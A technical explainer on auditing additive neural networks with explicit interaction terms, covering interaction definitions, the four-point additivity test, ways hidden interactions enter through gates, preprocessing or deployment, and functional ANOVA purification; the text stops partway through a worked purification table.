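# Auditing additive neural networks with explicit interaction terms: what the structure shows and what it cannot rule out

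## What an additive network is and what an audit of it is meant to establish

An additive neural network outputs a sum of small functions, each of which takes one input or a stated pair of inputs. It is the neural version of the generalised additive model (GAM), a statistical method from the 1980s, and people use it mostly on tabular data such as medical records and credit files. Because the output is a sum, a person can in principle inspect each function separately. An audit tries to establish that the only combinations of inputs that affect the output are those that appear explicitly in the sum.

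### From a straight line to a sum of networks

The starting point is linear regression. As a running example, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, fit a line to the marks of students in Portuguese schools, on a scale from 0 to 20:

$$\text{predicted mathematics mark} = 10.46 + 0.77 \times (\text{Portuguese mark} - 12.55)$$

A student with the average mark in Portuguese, 12.55, gets a prediction of 10.46, and each further mark adds 0.77. With $K$ inputs the model has one coefficient for each:

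$$E[y] = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_K x_K$$

where $E[y]$ is the expected outcome. The formula forces each extra mark to add the same amount at the bottom of the scale as at the top. An additive model drops that restriction. It replaces each product $\beta_i x_i$ with a function $f_i(x_i)$, the *shape function* of that input, which may bend or jump and which anyone can draw as a curve.

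Many outcomes are yes-or-no events, and there a sum of curves can easily come out below 0 or above 1, which makes no sense as a probability. A *link function* $g$ solves this. It is a fixed function that relates the expected outcome to the sum. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ the usual choice is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value, positive or negative. The GAM is then

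$$g(E[y]) = \beta + \sum_{i} f_i(x_i)$$

The right-hand side is the *score*. Model builders normally shift each curve to average zero over the data, so the constant $\beta$ sets the overall level.

In a GAM the contribution of one input never depends on another. The pairwise additive model, or GA2M, relaxes this for a list $P$ of selected pairs:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta + \sum_{i} f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)\in P} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

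A pair function needs a heatmap where a single-input function needs a curve, but a person can still look at it. The neural additive model (NAM) keeps the GAM formula and makes every shape function its own small neural network, with its own weights $\theta_i$:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta + \sum_{i} \mathrm{NN}_i(x_i;\theta_i)$$

Network $i$ receives only $x_i$, and the networks' outputs combine only in the final sum. Training adjusts all the networks together. Adding a two-input network for each selected pair of inputs turns the NAM into a neural GA2M.

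Hastie and Tibshirani (1986) introduced the generalized additive model (GAM) in *Generalized Additive Models*. With one input, a statistician can estimate a curve by averaging the outcomes of nearby cases, but with many inputs too few cases lie near each other for this to work. Their procedure, backfitting, therefore estimates one curve at a time. It subtracts all the other curves from the outcome, smooths what remains against one input, and repeats this for each input in turn until the error stops falling. On a breast cancer dataset with three inputs (age, year of operation, number of positive lymph nodes), a model with straight lines explained 7% of the deviance, a measure of misfit, and a model with three curves explained 13%. A formula that other statisticians had built by hand, which included the product of age and year, explained 15%. Hastie and Tibshirani allowed for interactions by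 treating such a product as a new input, but the analyst had to think of the product first. Lou, Caruana and colleagues automated that step in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013), using a screening method called FAST that ranks all possible pairs and adding a small number of them to the model. On many of their datasets the resulting models, called GA2Ms, came close to models with no restriction on form, and sometimes beat them. Lou and colleagues suspect that limited data make functions of many inputs hard to estimate, so leaving them out loses little accuracy.

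*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) built the curves of a GAM from neural networks, partly so that GAMs could use the training tools of deep learning. The most accurate GAMs at the time used very large numbers of decision trees instead. The accuracy lost by keeping the model additive varied between datasets. In predicting deaths in intensive care, the neural additive model (NAM) had an AUC (a measure of accuracy, where higher is better) of 0.830, compared with 0.832 for an unrestricted network and 0.791 for logistic regression. On Californian house prices, a NAM without pair terms had an error of 0.562, about 14% higher than the unrestricted network's 0.492.

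### What counts as an interaction

Take a made-up model that predicts whether a borrower will default on a loan. Two of its inputs record whether the borrower paid a bill late in the past year and whether the borrower is using most of the available credit. With everything else fixed, it gives these scores on the log-odds scale:

| | No late payment | Late payment | Effect of the late payment |
|---|---|---|---|
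| Low credit use | −3.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| High credit use | −2.5 | −0.5 | +2.0 |

A late payment adds 1.0 to the score when credit use is low and 2.0 when it is high. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of the other. Because of it, no sum of two single-input functions can reproduce the whole table. Such a sum could do so if the score for a late payment with high credit use were −1.5 instead of −0.5, because a late payment would then add 1.0 in both rows.

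The size of the departure is a difference across the four cells, here $(-0.5) - (-2.5) - (-2.0) + (-3.0) = 1.0$. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, gives the general form. Take any two cases $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, and write $x^{(i)}$ and $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$ for the same two cases after they have swapped their values of input $i$. Then compute

$$Q_i(x,\tilde{x}) = f(x) - f(x^{(i)}) - f(\tilde{x}^{(i)}) + f(\tilde{x})$$

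Di Cecco proves that, if every combination of input values is possible, $Q_i$ is zero for all inputs and all pairs of cases exactly when $f$ is a sum of single-input functions.

All this refers to the score, but whether an interaction appears depends on the scale. If the bottom cell is again −1.5, the model has no interaction in its score. When the scores are converted into probabilities, however, a late payment raises the risk of default from 4.7% to 11.9% when credit use is low, and from 7.6% to 18.2% when it is high. The increase is about 7 percentage points at low credit use and nearly 11 at high use, and the difference comes entirely from the link function. A plot of predicted probabilities will therefore show interactions in a model that has none in its score.

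An *interaction term* is a function of two or more inputs that no sum of functions of fewer inputs can reproduce. A formula with two inputs in it therefore does not always contain an interaction. Lou and colleagues give the example $\log(x_1^2 x_3) + x_2 x_3$. The logarithm contains both $x_1$ and $x_3$, but it equals $2\log x_1 + \log x_3$, a sum of functions of one input each, so only $x_2 x_3$ is an interaction.

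Nothing stops a model builder from going beyond pairs. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, write the general model as

$$F(x) = b + \sum_{T \in \mathcal{H}} f_T(x_T)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is a list of sets of inputs and each $f_T$ depends only on the inputs in its set $T$. The *order* of a term is the number of inputs it takes, and the order of the model is that of its largest term. A GAM has order one and a GA2M order two. An ordinary network has no such limit, since any of its inputs may combine with any others.

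### One prediction by hand

Give the loan model a third input, the length of the borrower's credit history, with a shape function of its own. A borrower has paid late, uses most of the available credit and has a ten-year history. The model adds up:

| Term | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Constant | −3.0 |
| Late payment | +1.0 |
| High credit use | +0.5 |
| Late payment and high credit use together | +1.0 |
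| Ten years of credit history | −0.4 |
| Score | −0.9 |

Undoing the log-odds gives the probability of default:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.9}} = \frac{1}{1+2.46} \approx 0.289$$

So the model predicts a 28.9% risk. Without the pair term the score would be −1.9 and the risk 13.0%. An auditor who looked only at the three curves would miss more than half of this borrower's predicted risk. (To keep the arithmetic short, each function here is zero at a reference value, such as no late payment, and not zero on average. That choice moves amounts from one row of the table to another and leaves the prediction alone.)

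### The auditor's hope

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for using a model of this kind. Rudin objects to the common practice of building an opaque model and then a second, simpler model to explain it. If the explanation always agreed with the original, she argues, the original would be unnecessary. In practice they sometimes disagree, and an explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10% of decisions, which may be decisions about parole. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people read the same model that computes the answer. Rudin also disputes that opaque models are usually much more accurate, at least on structured data with meaningful inputs. For certain high-stakes decisions, she suggests a rule that nobody may deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs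 as well. Her own main examples are short rule lists and point-scoring systems, but she counts additivity among the constraints that can make a model interpretable.

Agarwal and colleagues make the same claim more strongly for NAMs. They write that the curves are "an exact description of how NAMs compute a prediction", and with few inputs the curves fit on a single page. The success researchers often cite is an additive model for pneumonia patients. Di Cecco recounts that its curves showed the model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) extend the hope to language models, whose opacity they see as an obstacle to safe deployment. Their survey covers language models designed to have readable structure and traces that work back to GAMs, GA2Ms and neural additive models.

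In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) urge caution about calling these models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use, mainly because quite different sets of curves can predict equally well.

An auditor would like to be able to say, roughly, that they have looked at every term, so they know every combination of inputs that can move the model's score, and that none of these combinations is a problem. Justifying that claim requires at least five things.

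1. The form is real. The deployed system computes the sum on paper and nothing else. If some earlier step has already mixed credit use into the "credit history" input, the curve for credit history is secretly a function of two things.
2. The terms are unique. Otherwise two auditors could read two different sets of curves off the same predictions. Hastie and Tibshirani warned in 1986 that dependence among the inputs allows this.
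3. The builder found the relevant interactions. A GA2M contains only the pairs that somebody, or some screening method, put into it.
4. People can search and read the terms. As Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, point out, $D$ inputs form $D(D-1)/2$ pairs, so a model with 100 inputs and every pair has 4,950 heatmaps on top of its 100 curves. Nobody is going to study them all with care.
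5. The inputs mean what their names say. Agarwal and colleagues concede in a footnote that GAMs are interpretable only if their inputs are.

The additive structure helps with these to very different degrees. If a GA2M really has this form, its score is guaranteed to contain no interaction of three or more of its inputs, but the form provides no evidence that the inputs are named accurately.

### What the model contains and what the world contains

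The condition about relevant interactions is ambiguous. The "relevant" interactions could be the combinations of inputs that the model contains, or the combinations that matter among real borrowers or patients, including any that the model has missed. Freiesleben and colleagues call work on the model's own behaviour *model audit* and work on the world *scientific inference*, and they complain that interpretability research often conflates the two.

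In their regression on school marks, the model's coefficient is exactly 0.77, which anyone can read off the formula. As an estimate of the relationship among students, it has a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91, and even that interval relies on assumptions such as a straight-line relationship. The coefficient also describes an association, so without further assumptions it does not show that better Portuguese lessons would raise marks in mathematics.

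The same choice arises in methods that divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares two ways of calculating this credit and concludes that neither is right in general, since the choice depends on whether the user wants to describe the model or the data.

Rudin gives an example in which mixing up the two did damage. The news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica built a linear model of the scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in all the datasets she has worked with, so a stand-in model can reproduce a score quite well through race even if the score never uses it. An additive model would need no stand-in, because its list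 of terms shows whether race is an input. Finding out whether the people who get high scores are disproportionately black would still require data on the population.

The interactions in a model may not match those in the world. A pair term in the loan model may reflect an accident of the training data rather than how people repay loans. The auditor should still report it, because it changes real decisions. The model can also omit a real interaction. Suppose that high credit use is especially risky for borrowers with a short credit history, and the model has no term for that pair. An auditor who reports that the term is absent is correct, but the model still underestimates those borrowers' risk. The repayment records would reveal the omission, because these borrowers would default more often than the model predicted, but the curves and heatmaps would not.

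## Checking that the deployed network really is the sum it is said to be

An auditor can check whether a network is additive by reading its code and weights, or by running it and comparing outputs. Reading gives the stronger result because it covers every case, including those unlike anything in the data. If no path through the network joins two inputs before the final addition, the network can only add their separate contributions.

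### How each design keeps the inputs apart

For a NAM, the inspector checks that each small network receives one column of the data and that only the link function comes after the addition. Two features of the NAMs that Agarwal and colleagues trained may look suspicious. Their version for several outcomes has several networks per input and adds their outputs with different weights for each outcome. This is harmless, because the weights stay fixed after training and the weighted sum of one input's networks is still a function of that input alone. They also average the outputs of several trained NAMs. An average of additive scores is additive, but an average of probabilities generally isn't additive on the log-odds scale, so the inspector has to check whether the code averages scores or probabilities.

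Programmers can also build a NAM as one large network with a mask, a table of zeros and ones that deletes every connection between the parts belonging to different inputs. Each first-layer unit should then have a nonzero weight from only one input, and each later unit should draw only on units that belong to the same input. The inspector should check for these zeros in the saved weights, because a mask in the code does not guarantee them. When Di Cecco cut a trained dense network down to a NAM, the training algorithm, Adam, moved the deleted weights away from zero, because it updates each weight using a running average of past gradients, which still included gradients from before the deletion. The departure from additivity grew from about $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-2}$ while accuracy looked normal. Reapplying the mask after every training step fixed this.

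*GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) models each pair of inputs with a network that has two input nodes. Training first fits all the single-input networks and removes those that contribute little. It then fits networks for a limited number of pairs to the errors left over, prunes those too, and adjusts all the remaining networks together. A pair can be included only if the single-input network for at least one of its inputs was kept. The inspector compares the list of remaining terms with the input nodes of each network and confirms that the removed networks contribute exactly zero. The inspector cannot infer from the name GAMI-Net that a model has no terms larger than pairs, because Yang and colleagues note that the same design could include them.

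The network in *NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) becomes additive gradually during training. It consists of layers of decision trees that can be trained like an ordinary neural network, and each tree at first splits on a weighted mixture of all the inputs. Over the first 4,000 training steps, the weights in each mixture move towards 1 for one input and 0 for the rest. All the splits in a tree use the same input, and a gate passes one tree's output to a later tree only if both use the same input. In the pairwise version, NODE-GA2M, each tree uses two inputs, and the gate requires both trees to use the same pair.

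The inspector needs to check that every selection weight is exactly 0 or 1. If a tree puts 0.98 on credit use and 0.02 on income, it compares the mixture with a threshold, so income decides which branch borrowers close to the threshold take. Chang and colleagues switch to exact zeros and ones after step 4,000, so the risk lies in models saved earlier and in implementations that skip the switch. Their design also has "attention" weights between trees. These are constant once training ends, unlike attention weights in language models, which depend on the input, so they create no interaction.

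Boosted trees are easier to inspect. A tree's output is a sum over its leaves, and each leaf depends only on the inputs along the path to it, so the tree's order is at most the largest number of different inputs on any one path. A sum of one-split trees is a GAM. A tree with two levels of splits can use three inputs, one at the root and a different one on each side, and still have order two.

The trees themselves are better evidence of which inputs interact than a setting that restricts interactions. *Feature Interaction Constraints*, a page in the documentation for the XGBoost boosting library, explains how users can list groups of inputs that may interact. Suppose one group contains inputs 0 and 1 and another contains 1, 3 and 4. According to the page, a path that splits on 0 and then on 1 may next split on 3, because input 1 belongs to both groups. Inputs 0 and 3 can therefore interact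 even though no group contains both. A particular release may also behave differently from its documentation, so the inspector should list the inputs on every path of the saved trees.

The explainable boosting machine, a boosted-tree GA2M, stores each term as a lookup table. InterpretML's reference page, *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, says that the attribute `term_features_` lists the inputs of every term. By default, the number of pairs requested is 0.9 times the number of inputs, so a model with 20 inputs gets 18 pairs unless the user changes the setting. Users can also request larger terms, and a worked example, InterpretML's *Custom Interactions*, adds three-way ones. The inspector can then check that the sum of the term contributions and the intercept, passed through the inverse link function, reproduces the model's prediction. The inspector should also search the code for an initial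 score, which the prediction function accepts and which may come from another model. In a system that uses one, the lookup tables supply only part of the score.

### Testing the sum from outside

An auditor who can only run the model can use the four-point difference $Q_i(x,\tilde{x})$ from the loan example. To compute it, the auditor adds the scores of two cases $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, swaps their values of input $i$, and subtracts the two new scores.

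Take $x = (3,5)$ and $\tilde{x} = (1,2)$. Swapping their first inputs gives $(1,5)$ and $(3,2)$. Adding the outputs for the original pair and subtracting those for the swapped pair gives $15 - 5 - 6 + 2 = 6$ for the product $x_1x_2$ and $8 - 6 - 5 + 3 = 0$ for the sum $x_1 + x_2$. In general, the product gives $(x_1-\tilde{x}_1)(x_2-\tilde{x}_2)$, which is zero only when the two cases agree on at least one input.

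Di Cecco's proof that $Q_i$ vanishes everywhere exactly when $f$ is additive is short. If $f$ is a sum of single-input functions, each function appears in $Q_i$ twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, at matching values, so everything cancels. For the other direction, choose any reference case $c$ and write $(c_i, x_{-i})$ for the case $x$ with its value of input $i$ replaced by $c_i$. Setting $Q_i(x,c) = 0$ and rearranging gives

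$$f(x) = f(c_i, x_{-i}) + \big[f(x_i, c_{-i}) - f(c)\big]$$

The bracket depends on $x_i$ alone. Replacing the first input by its reference value therefore changes the output by an amount that depends only on the first input. Doing the same for the second input, then the third and so on eventually turns $x$ into $c$, and adding up the changes gives

$$f(x) = f(c) + \sum_i \big[f(x_i, c_{-i}) - f(c)\big]$$

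which is a constant plus functions of one input each. The proof evaluates $f$ at mixtures of $x$ and $c$, which is why it needs every combination of input values to be possible.

The auditor should run the test on the score, before the link function is applied, because the link function creates interactions. A GA2M will still fail because its pair terms are interactions, so the auditor can subtract the outputs of the listed pair terms from the score and test the remainder, which should be a GAM.

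A more familiar test for interactions, the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i \partial x_j$, does not work for the many networks that use ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$. In a smooth additive function this derivative is zero everywhere, so a nonzero value reveals an interaction. But a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, and on each piece all second derivatives are zero whether or not the inputs interact. For example, the mixed derivative of $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is zero wherever it exists, but the four-point difference for the cases $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. The four-point difference would also be zero if all four points lay on the same flat piece, so the auditor needs many pairs of cases, some of them far apart.

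Di Cecco also suggests a visual version of the test. An auditor plots the predicted outcome against one input while holding the others fixed, then repeats this with the others fixed at different values. In an additive model, the curves have the same shape and differ only in height. Di Cecco drew these curves for a dense network trained on California house prices, holding the other inputs at their averages. As training removed the interactions, the curves for latitude and longitude changed shape considerably, while those for income and house age hardly changed.

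### How much of the interaction does a network need?

Because the four-point difference is cheap to compute, Di Cecco could also use it in training. The training loss becomes the prediction error plus $\lambda$ times the average of $Q_i^2$, so a larger $\lambda$ pushes an ordinary network harder towards additivity. These are results for the house prices, in units of \$100,000, with three training runs at each setting:

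| $\lambda$ | Remaining interaction (average $Q_i^2$) | Test error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.370 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.399 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.423 |
| 300 | 0.00011 | 0.470 |

The weakest penalty removed 91% of the interaction and raised the error by only 0.008. So most of the interaction in the original network affected its predictions of house prices but did little to make them more accurate. But a larger unrestricted network had an error of 0.28, compared with 0.38 to 0.39 for most of the exactly additive networks, and Di Cecco attributes the gap mainly to the joint effect of latitude and longitude.

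Additivity sometimes helped on smaller datasets. For red wine quality, a penalty of $\lambda = 3$ lowered the error from 0.480 to 0.454, and on a concrete-strength dataset, a sum of one-split trees had half the error of the dense network. On three small clinical datasets, every additive method beat the dense network in the two classification tasks, but the tree-based model was slightly worse at predicting diabetes progression, with an error of 0.332 against 0.320. This contradicts Di Cecco's statement that every additive method beat the dense network on all three.

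The size of an interaction early in training was a poor guide to whether it would survive the penalty. In one run on the house prices, the interaction involving latitude started at 0.90 and shrank by a factor of more than 1,300. The one involving average occupancy started as the smallest, at 0.011, but shrank only sixfold and ended as the largest. Over five runs on each of four datasets, the rank correlation between early and final size averaged 0.25 and ranged from −0.26 to 0.81. Di Cecco used these results to correct an earlier conclusion, based on single runs, that the two were unrelated. An auditor therefore cannot rely on measurements from an earlier checkpoint or from another training run of the same model.

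Choosing $\lambda$ for accuracy can remove most of the additivity, as happened on the house prices when an automatic search selected a value of about 0.06. Di Cecco recommends deciding how much interaction is acceptable before choosing $\lambda$.

Even a strongly penalised network is only nearly additive. Cutting it down to a NAM makes it exactly additive, but each unit must first be assigned to an input. When Di Cecco assigned each unit to its strongest input, the assignment collapsed onto a single input and cut off median income and both coordinates. The resulting model was worse than linear regression, and no error message appeared. Limiting the number of units per input solved the problem.

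Di Cecco's other route keeps a dense network $g$ and changes how the code uses it. With $\bar{x}$ for the average case, the prediction is

$$F(x) = g(\bar{x}) + \sum_i \big[g(x_i, \bar{x}_{-i}) - g(\bar{x})\big]$$

This is exactly additive whatever $g$ is, because each bracket varies only one input. Training the brackets one at a time, as in backfitting, improved the model for about 15 rounds, and then the error rose above 1,000. Backfitting requires the other curves to stay fixed while one is updated, but here all the curves share the same weights. Training them together gave an error of 0.376, the lowest of the exactly additive neural networks on this dataset. An auditor cannot tell from the weights file whether the deployed code computes this sum or calls $g(x)$ directly, which is not guaranteed to be additive.

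### Where a passed test can mislead

The theorem requires $Q_i$ to be zero for all pairs of cases, but an auditor can only try some. If an interaction shows up in one pair out of 10,000, a test on 10,000 random pairs has a 37% chance of missing it. An interaction that rare can also be hard to detect in an average. On the house prices, if it changed the four-point difference by \$100,000, it would add 0.0001 to the average of $Q_i^2$. That is about the level at which Di Cecco's measurements stopped falling, which the paper attributes to random sampling. The auditor should therefore look at the largest values of $Q_i$ as well as the average.

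Testing more pairs does not show how the network treats values that never occur in the data. If no borrower in the file is over 90, swapping ages between borrowers will never produce one, and a dense network could combine age and income in any way above that age. A NAM's curve for age may be just as wrong above 90, since it was fitted without data there, but a given age would still contribute the same amount whatever the borrower's income.

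The swaps can also produce people who do not exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history. A nonzero difference then proves the model contains an interaction, though possibly one that no real applicant will trigger.

### Sums whose terms depend on the other inputs

Some models add up one contribution per input but are still not additive. *Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) gives each input several small networks, called experts, that receive only that input. The input's contribution is a weighted average of its experts' outputs. The weights come from a gate that receives all the inputs, so each contribution can depend on the other inputs.

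If the gate's weights for one input's experts depend on a second input, the first input's contribution can contain a product of the two. Suppose the first input has two experts, which output $10x_1$ and $-10x_1$, and the gate gives them the weights $(1 + x_2/10)/2$ and $(1 - x_2/10)/2$. For $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 5$, the experts output 30 and −30 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The contribution is $22.5 - 7.5 = 15$, which equals $x_1x_2$. A table of contributions would credit all 15 to the first input and show no pair term. Xiong and colleagues prove that the construction works for the product of any two bounded continuous functions, one of each input. They present this as a strength because it lets the model approximate any GA2M as closely as desired.

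Each input's contribution is a weighted average of its experts' outputs, so it always lies in the band between the lowest and highest output. One argument for this design is that a single plot per input, with its band, is easier to inspect than a heatmap for every pair. But the band does not show which other inputs move the contribution within it.

A penalty that pulls the experts together narrows the band. Xiong and colleagues measure the result with an additivity score, the average share of variation in each contribution that is explained by its own input. A NAM scores 1. On Californian house prices, their recommended penalty gave a score of 0.562 and an error of 0.451. The strongest penalty gave a score of 1.000 and an error of 0.582, while an ordinary NAM had an error of 0.572. The extra accuracy at the recommended setting came from interactions, and an auditor should treat that model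 as having no limit on the order of its interactions.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces *conditionally additive local models*, or CALMs, which give an input several curves and choose among them by simple conditions on other inputs. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 to the predicted number of rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

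Unlike a gate, these conditions are short enough for the auditor to read in full, but they make the curves harder to use. In the same model, the temperature curve switches between 6 and 7 in the morning, so changing the hour across that point also changes the contribution of temperature. The hour's curve omits this jump, which ranges from 36 to 334 rentals, and the plots mark its position with a dotted line. By default, a curve can have conditions on up to two other inputs, so a single curve can be part of a three-way interaction that no GA2M could express. "The hour's curve on working days" depends on two inputs, so it belongs in the audit's list of interactions. The four-point difference detects both gates and switches, provided the sampled pairs make them change.

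### From the raw data to the running system

A correct network can still receive inputs that somebody has already mixed. The Credit dataset, on which both Agarwal and colleagues and Chang and colleagues report results, is an example. To protect privacy, its publishers replaced the details of card transactions with principal components, which are weighted sums of the original fields. Suppose a component is $0.6a + 0.8b$ and its shape function is a square. Then the model computes

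$$(0.6a + 0.8b)^2 = 0.36a^2 + 0.96ab + 0.64b^2$$

and the middle term is an interaction between $a$ and $b$. The model is additive in the components and not in anything a bank employee would recognise. Yang and colleagues avoid weighted combinations of inputs in their own design because their practical meaning is usually hard to explain.

Preprocessing that treats each column separately adds no hidden interactions. Chang and colleagues rescale every column to a bell curve and replace each category with a number based on the average outcome in that category, and a function of one rescaled column is still a function of one input. The inspector should look for steps that combine several columns into one, such as calculating a debt-to-income ratio or filling in a missing credit history by predicting it from age and income. The inspector should also check code that runs after the sum, because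 a rule that rejects young applicants with high scores, for example, adds an interaction that appears in no term. Running the four-point test from the raw fields to the final score, before any decision rule, checks the preprocessing and the network together.

The auditor also needs evidence that the running version is the one they inspected. Retraining with the same script is not enough. InterpretML changed its default training method in version 0.5.1, in February 2024, with a warning that the change may alter the learned curves. The library also has functions that can rescale a term, delete it or make its curve monotonic after training. It can export a fitted model as a text file, so an auditor can compare the terms of the audited and deployed models line by line.

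Even if the files match, the server may have loaded a different one. To check, the auditor can send stored cases through the live system and compare its scores with sums calculated from the audited terms. The cases should cover every term, including rare categories and missing values, because an edit to one corner of a heatmap changes scores only for cases that fall in that corner. The operator can also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the loaded model with each decision. An auditor who trusts the system that writes the record can then check which version made each decision.

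## Fixing one form for the terms, and what correlated inputs leave undecided

An auditor who has confirmed that a network computes a sum cannot always take its terms at face value, because different sets of terms can add up to the same function. Take $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$. As it stands, each input raises the output on its own and the two reinforce each other. *SCAN* (2026), which introduces a way of fitting additive networks with high-order terms, rewrites the same function as

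$$-x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2 + 2)$$

where the first input's own term slopes downwards. A third version, $(1+x_1)(1+x_2) - 1$, has no single-input terms at all. All three give the same output for every input, but an auditor who looked only at the curve for $x_1$ would report a positive effect, a negative effect or none.

Statisticians call this a problem of *identifiability*. In its mild form, the auditor knows the function exactly and only has to agree with other auditors on one way of writing it. In its severe form, the inputs are so strongly related that the data do not determine the function itself, and a convention for writing the terms cannot fix that.

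### One interaction, written as AND or as OR

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the mild form with two inputs that can each be 0 or 1. AND is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR is 1 if at least one of them is. Each is the sum of a constant, two single-input terms (*main effects*) and a multiple of the same pattern, although their heatmaps look like different kinds of interaction. The shared pattern is a centred XOR, which equals +1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they match.

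To split AND by hand, start with its average over the four cells, which is 0.25. The average is 0.5 when $x_1 = 1$ and 0 when $x_1 = 0$, so the main effect of $x_1$ is +0.25 or −0.25, and the same holds for $x_2$. OR has an average of 0.75 and the same main effects. The rest is the interaction:

| $x_1, x_2$ | AND | Constant and main effects | Left over | OR | Constant and main effects | Left over |
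|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

In formulas,

$$\text{AND} = 0.25 + 0.5(x_1 - 0.5) + 0.5(x_2 - 0.5) - 0.25\,\text{XOR}$$
$$\text{OR} = 0.75 + 0.5(x_1 - 0.5) + 0.5(x_2 - 0.5) + 0.25\,\text{XOR}$$

The two interactions have the same shape and size and opposite signs.

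OR also equals $x_1 + x_2 - \text{AND}$, so one training run could produce an OR heatmap with two flat curves, and another could produce two rising curves with a negative AND heatmap. The first version suggests that the inputs matter only jointly, and the second suggests that each matters by itself and that their effects partly overlap.

The four-point difference from the additivity test is the same however the function is written. It is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ for AND and $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ for OR. So the auditor can settle whether two inputs interact before choosing a convention. The convention determines how much of the function goes into the heatmap and how much into the curves.

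### The functional ANOVA decomposition

The usual convention is the functional ANOVA decomposition, which writes a function as

$$F = f_0 + (f_1 + f_2 + \dots) + (f_{12} + f_{13} + \dots) + \dots$$

where $f_0$ is a constant, $f_i$ depends only on input $i$, and $f_{ij}$ depends only on inputs $i$ and $j$. It assigns as much as possible to the lower orders. "As much as possible" only has a meaning relative to a distribution $w$ of the inputs. Given $w$, the constant $f_0$ is the average of $F$, every curve averages zero, and every pair term satisfies

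$$\sum_{x_i} w(x_i, x_j)\, f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) = 0 \quad \text{for each value of } x_j$$

and the same with $i$ and $j$ exchanged. In other words, every row and every column of the heatmap has a weighted average of zero. If a row had some other average, that average would depend on one input only and would belong in that input's curve. A term with more inputs must average zero over any one of them, whatever the values of the others. These conditions are equivalent to requiring that a term be uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its own inputs.

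With independent inputs, averages give the terms directly:

$$f_i(x_i) = E[F \mid x_i] - f_0, \qquad f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) = E[F \mid x_i, x_j] - E[F \mid x_i] - E[F \mid x_j] + f_0$$

This recipe fails when the inputs are dependent, because the average of $F$ at a given $x_i$ also reflects the values that the other inputs tend to take there. Suppose $F = x_1 + x_2$, and the two inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The average of $F$ at a given $x_1$ is then $1.9x_1$, although the term for $x_1$ is $x_1$.

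The decomposition still exists when inputs are dependent. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) covers continuous inputs on a bounded box where the probability density stays above a fixed positive value. Earlier authors had shown that exactly one decomposition exists under that condition, and the paper adds explicit building blocks for each term. For categorical inputs, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that works for any distribution, but the solution is guaranteed to be unique only if every combination of categories can occur.

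Suppose no borrower in a lender's file has both a late payment and high credit use. Only three of the four possible combinations then appear in the data, and a sum of two single-input functions can match any three values. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the file whether the two inputs interact. A model trained on the file will still give a score to a borrower who has both, and the auditor can compute that score.

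### Purification step by step

Lengerich and colleagues also provide an algorithm, *purification*, that rewrites a model in this form without changing any prediction. It applies to models whose terms are tables, such as boosted trees, and they suggest approximating other models with tables first. The algorithm starts with the highest-order terms. It subtracts the weighted average of each row from that row and adds it to the curve for the row's input. It then does the same for the columns, and repeats both steps until all the averages are zero. Finally, it moves the average of each curve into the constant.

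The loan model from the introduction had a constant of −3.0, +1.0 for a late payment, +0.5 for high credit use and +1.0 for both together. Give all four kinds of borrower equal weight. Purification then proceeds as follows:

| | Start | After the rows (credit use) | After the columns (late payment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair term: low use, no late payment | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Pair term: low use, late payment | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
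| Pair term: high use, no late payment | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Pair term: high use, late payment | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Credit use: low, high | 0, +0.5 | 0, +1.0 | 0, +1.0 |
| Late payment: no, yes | 0, +1.0 | 0, +1.0 | −0.25, +1.25 |

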